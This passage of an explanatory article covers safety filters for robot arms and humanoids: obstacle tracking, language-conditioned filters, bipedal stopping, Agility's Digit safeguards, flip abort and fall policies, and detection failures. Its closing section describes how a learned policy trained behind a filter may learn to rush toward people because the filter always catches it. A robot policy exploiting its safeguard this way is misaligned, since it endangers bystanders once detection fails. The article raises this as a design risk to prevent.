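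A filter also has to let the robot touch the object it is reaching for. Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Model Already Knows*, found that a small part of π0.5's network reliably concentrates on the object the policy is about to approach. Their filter reads this signal at every step and treats all other tracked objects as obstacles. They compared it with a filter that recorded the obstacle's position once at the start. The table shows their results averaged over the benchmark's four groups of tasks.

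| Obstacle and filter | Task completed | Collision | Completed without collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Still, close to the target** | | | |
| No filter | 55% | 88% | 12% |
| Position recorded once | 73% | 18% | 63% |
| Position updated at every step | 68% | 24% | 60% |
| **Moving** | | | |
| No filter | 69% | 76% | 21% |
| Position recorded once | 64% | 71% | 26% |
| Position updated at every step | 69% | 27% | 56% |

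When the obstacles stayed still, both filters helped the robot finish its task, probably because a collision often ruins the attempt. When the obstacles moved, the filter that used their old position helped little. A person at a table moves all the time, so the moving-obstacle results in the lower half of the results table are more relevant.

The updated filter sometimes lowered the robot's completion rate, which fell from 63.5% to 45.5% in the longest tasks with moving obstacles. The filter also protects only the end of the arm, so the elbow can still hit something. Park and colleagues trained their tracker to find objects that a robot can handle, so a designer would have to extend it before it could help protect someone's forearm.

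Geometric filters like these can't enforce a rule such as "don't carry hot coffee over anyone's arm" unless an engineer translates it into distances. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) trained filters that take the rule as a written instruction. These filters reduced collisions and worked more reliably when the simulator supplied the exact positions of obstacles. When they used camera images instead, collision rates stayed high in a grasping task and a wiping task. Inferred constraints could also supply such rules, but a filter would have the same trouble recognising from images when they apply.

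### Why a robot on two legs can't just stop

An emergency stop is a good fallback for an arm bolted to a table. A walking robot's body is usually moving ahead of the foot it stands on, so it has to take at least one more step to come to rest. In a simple model that treats the robot as a single mass on a weightless leg, that foot has to land a distance

x = v √(z/g)

ahead of the centre of mass, where v is the forward speed, z is the height of the centre of mass and g is the acceleration due to gravity. At 1 m/s and a height of 0.9 m, the distance is 0.30 m. If a person's foot is already there, the robot has to step somewhere else or fall.

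The American company Agility Robotics ran into a related problem with Digit, its warehouse humanoid, when a safeguard created a new hazard. According to Agility's *Built for the Real World*, the company once connected the robot to an external safety controller, and the robot fell when communication with the controller failed. Agility then put a safety controller on board, a dedicated industrial computer that steps in if the main control system makes a bad decision.

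Agility also added a category 1 stop to Digit, which brings the robot to a controlled halt before cutting the power. heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* explains that the motors keep their power until the robot can stop without falling over. Agility didn't consider this enough to guarantee people's safety and kept every deployed Digit behind physical barriers.

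### Continue, abort or fall

A robot in the middle of a flip has even fewer options, because it can't change its path through the air. In *Continue, Abort, or Fall*, Ju, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out that a tracking policy is no help once the robot has left the recorded movement, because early termination ended training attempts at that point and the policy never practised what comes next.

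The team trained two backup policies. An abort policy gives up the flip and tries to land on its feet. A protective-fall policy accepts the fall and shields the head and hands, using a reward for low impact instead of demonstrated falls. Two further networks estimate, 50 times a second, the probability V that the flip policy or the abort policy would get through the next second without anything but the feet touching the ground. The robot then applies these rules in order:

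1. Continue the flip if V_flip is above 0.2.
2. Otherwise abort if V_abort is above 0.87.
3. Otherwise fall protectively.

During a flip, the robot can move down this list but not back up. The threshold of 0.2 is low because the team wanted to interrupt at most 1% of the flips that would have succeeded. The table shows results for a simulated Unitree G1 doing front flips under strong random disturbances.

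| Version | Flip completed | Head hit the ground | Fell | Mean peak head force in falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip policy alone | 62.1% | 27.7% | 37.9% | 955 N |
| With abort only | 59.6% | 5.0% | 7.4% | 1,076 N |
| With protective fall only | 59.6% | 2.0% | 40.4% | 22 N |
| With both | 59.6% | 1.6% | 26.1% | 29 N |
| One network trained to flip and limit damage | 61.9% | 24.0% | 37.9% | 847 N |

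The backups reduced completed flips by 2.5 percentage points and almost eliminated blows to the head. A single network with both goals in its reward barely improved on the flip policy. Ju and colleagues also trained single networks to copy the decisions of a system that always chose the right backup. These networks learned how to fall but not when to give up the flip, and the robot's head hit the ground in at least 10% of attempts.

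The team's goal of protecting the robot's hardware affects which version looks best. With both backups, the robot fell in 26% of attempts, compared with 7% when it always tried to land on its feet. Someone standing close by would probably prefer the version that falls less often, even though its rare falls are harder on the robot's head. A designer who cared more about bystanders could lower the 0.87 threshold so that the robot tries to land on its feet more often.

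The complete system also ran on a real humanoid, the LimX Oli, which did side flips. In 15 of 18 trials, the last policy the system selected achieved its aim. The networks that estimate V use only the robot's own body sensors, so a person in the landing area doesn't affect the choice. Ju and colleagues note that an operator or a camera watching the area could send a stop request, and the robot would then choose between its backups in the same way. If the request arrives in mid-air, the robot will still come down in roughly the same place.

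### The robot that kneels

Agility's Digit 5, the humanoid that drops to its knees when a person comes round a corner, is meant to work without the barriers. According to the company's release, quoted by Tangermann, the robot monitors its surroundings for people and then avoids them, stops or sits down. Pearl (2026) reports in *New Humanoid Worker Bot Seems to Cower When It Encounters Humans* that Agility's technology chief, Pras Velagapudi, told Ars Technica that the response depends on what kind of human presence the robot detects. According to Claims Journal, the robot also uses lights or other visual signals and sounds to warn people before it moves.

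Once the robot is resting on the ground, an emergency stop can cut its power without toppling it onto anyone, but the robot needs time to lower itself. If that takes one second, a person walking at 1.6 m/s comes 1.6 m closer before the robot is stable, so it has to detect people from further away than a robot arm would.

Agility Robotics calls its goal cooperative safety, which it defines as working in the same space as people, without barriers, "at a safe distance". That doesn't include handing someone a cup, or working in shops or homes, where the company expects to need far more advanced technology and stronger evidence. Digit 5 is due to ship in 2027, according to Koetsier (2026) in *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One*. Neither Agility's account nor the press coverage gives a detection rate or a stopping distance, so there is little basis yet for judging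 how well the system works. Claims Journal cautions that legged humanoids remain less predictable than similar wheeled robots and pose a bigger risk to people nearby.

### What a filter can get wrong

All these safeguards depend on detecting people. If a camera system misses a person in one frame out of 100 at random, the gaps are too short to matter. Misses are dangerous when they persist, for example when someone crouches behind a box and stays hidden during the robot's whole approach. The guarantee in Wilkinson and colleagues' method holds only if the sensors never make an obstacle look smaller than it is.

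Agility wants developers to measure how often detection fails and to keep checking after deployment. Sensors elsewhere in the building can also help detect people hidden from the robot. Koetsier reports that Agility is working with FORT Robotics on sensing beyond the robot's cameras, and on a hand-held device that lets a supervisor stop a robot at once.

A filter also needs a correct model of how the robot responds. The one-dimensional example assumed that the arm follows every command instantly. With α = 2, the filter requires at most 1.2 m/s² of braking, which most arms can manage. With α = 10, the arm keeps moving at 0.6 m/s until the gap is 26 cm, and the filter then requires 6 m/s² of braking. An arm that can brake at only 2 m/s² needs 9 cm to stop, so it ends up 17 cm from the person, closer than the 20 cm limit allows.

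Hard braking looks jerky, and in the cup task it is also dangerous. While the arm brakes at 1.2 m/s², the coffee in a cup 8 cm wide rises about half a centimetre at the front edge. At 6 m/s² it rises 2.4 cm, enough to spill from a full cup. If a filter only prevents collisions, the robot could therefore brake hard enough to scald the person with spilled coffee. Engineers can add a limit on braking to the optimisation problem, but the robot then has to slow down earlier and wait more often.

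The filter can also interfere with the policy. Suppose the person's forearm lies across the route to the table and the policy keeps outputting commands to move straight ahead. If the nearest allowed command is to stand still, the robot arm waits until the person moves. If the filter pushes the arm sideways instead, it may cause distribution shift by putting the arm in a position that does not appear in the demonstrations.

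Wilkinson and colleagues treat the policy's predicted sequence of actions as a path. Their filter lets the arm leave the path to avoid an obstacle and then steers it back. This is meant to prevent the errors that build up when each action is corrected separately. The rise in completed tasks suggests that the approach works, at least on the benchmark.

Another solution is to train the policy with the filter on, so that it learns to get round the places where the filter would block it. Liu and colleagues' results support this for still obstacles. When they applied their limits to a simple hand-written controller, it got stuck near joint limits and complicated shapes, while the policy trained under the limits got closer to its targets. But with another robot driving around the room, the hand-written controller did better, because the moving obstacle kept it from getting stuck. For a cloned policy,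 the equivalent would be to record new demonstrations with the filter running, so that operators show how to continue after it intervenes.

Training with a filter carries a risk of its own. If the filter always stops the arm in time, rushing towards a person costs the policy nothing, and it may learn to do so. The habit becomes dangerous on the day the detector fails. Designers can discourage it by subtracting a penalty for every correction:

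r = r_task − w‖u − u_policy‖²

The policy then receives a higher reward when it stays within the limits by itself. To check whether it has learned to do so, engineers can turn off the filter in simulation and count the collisions.
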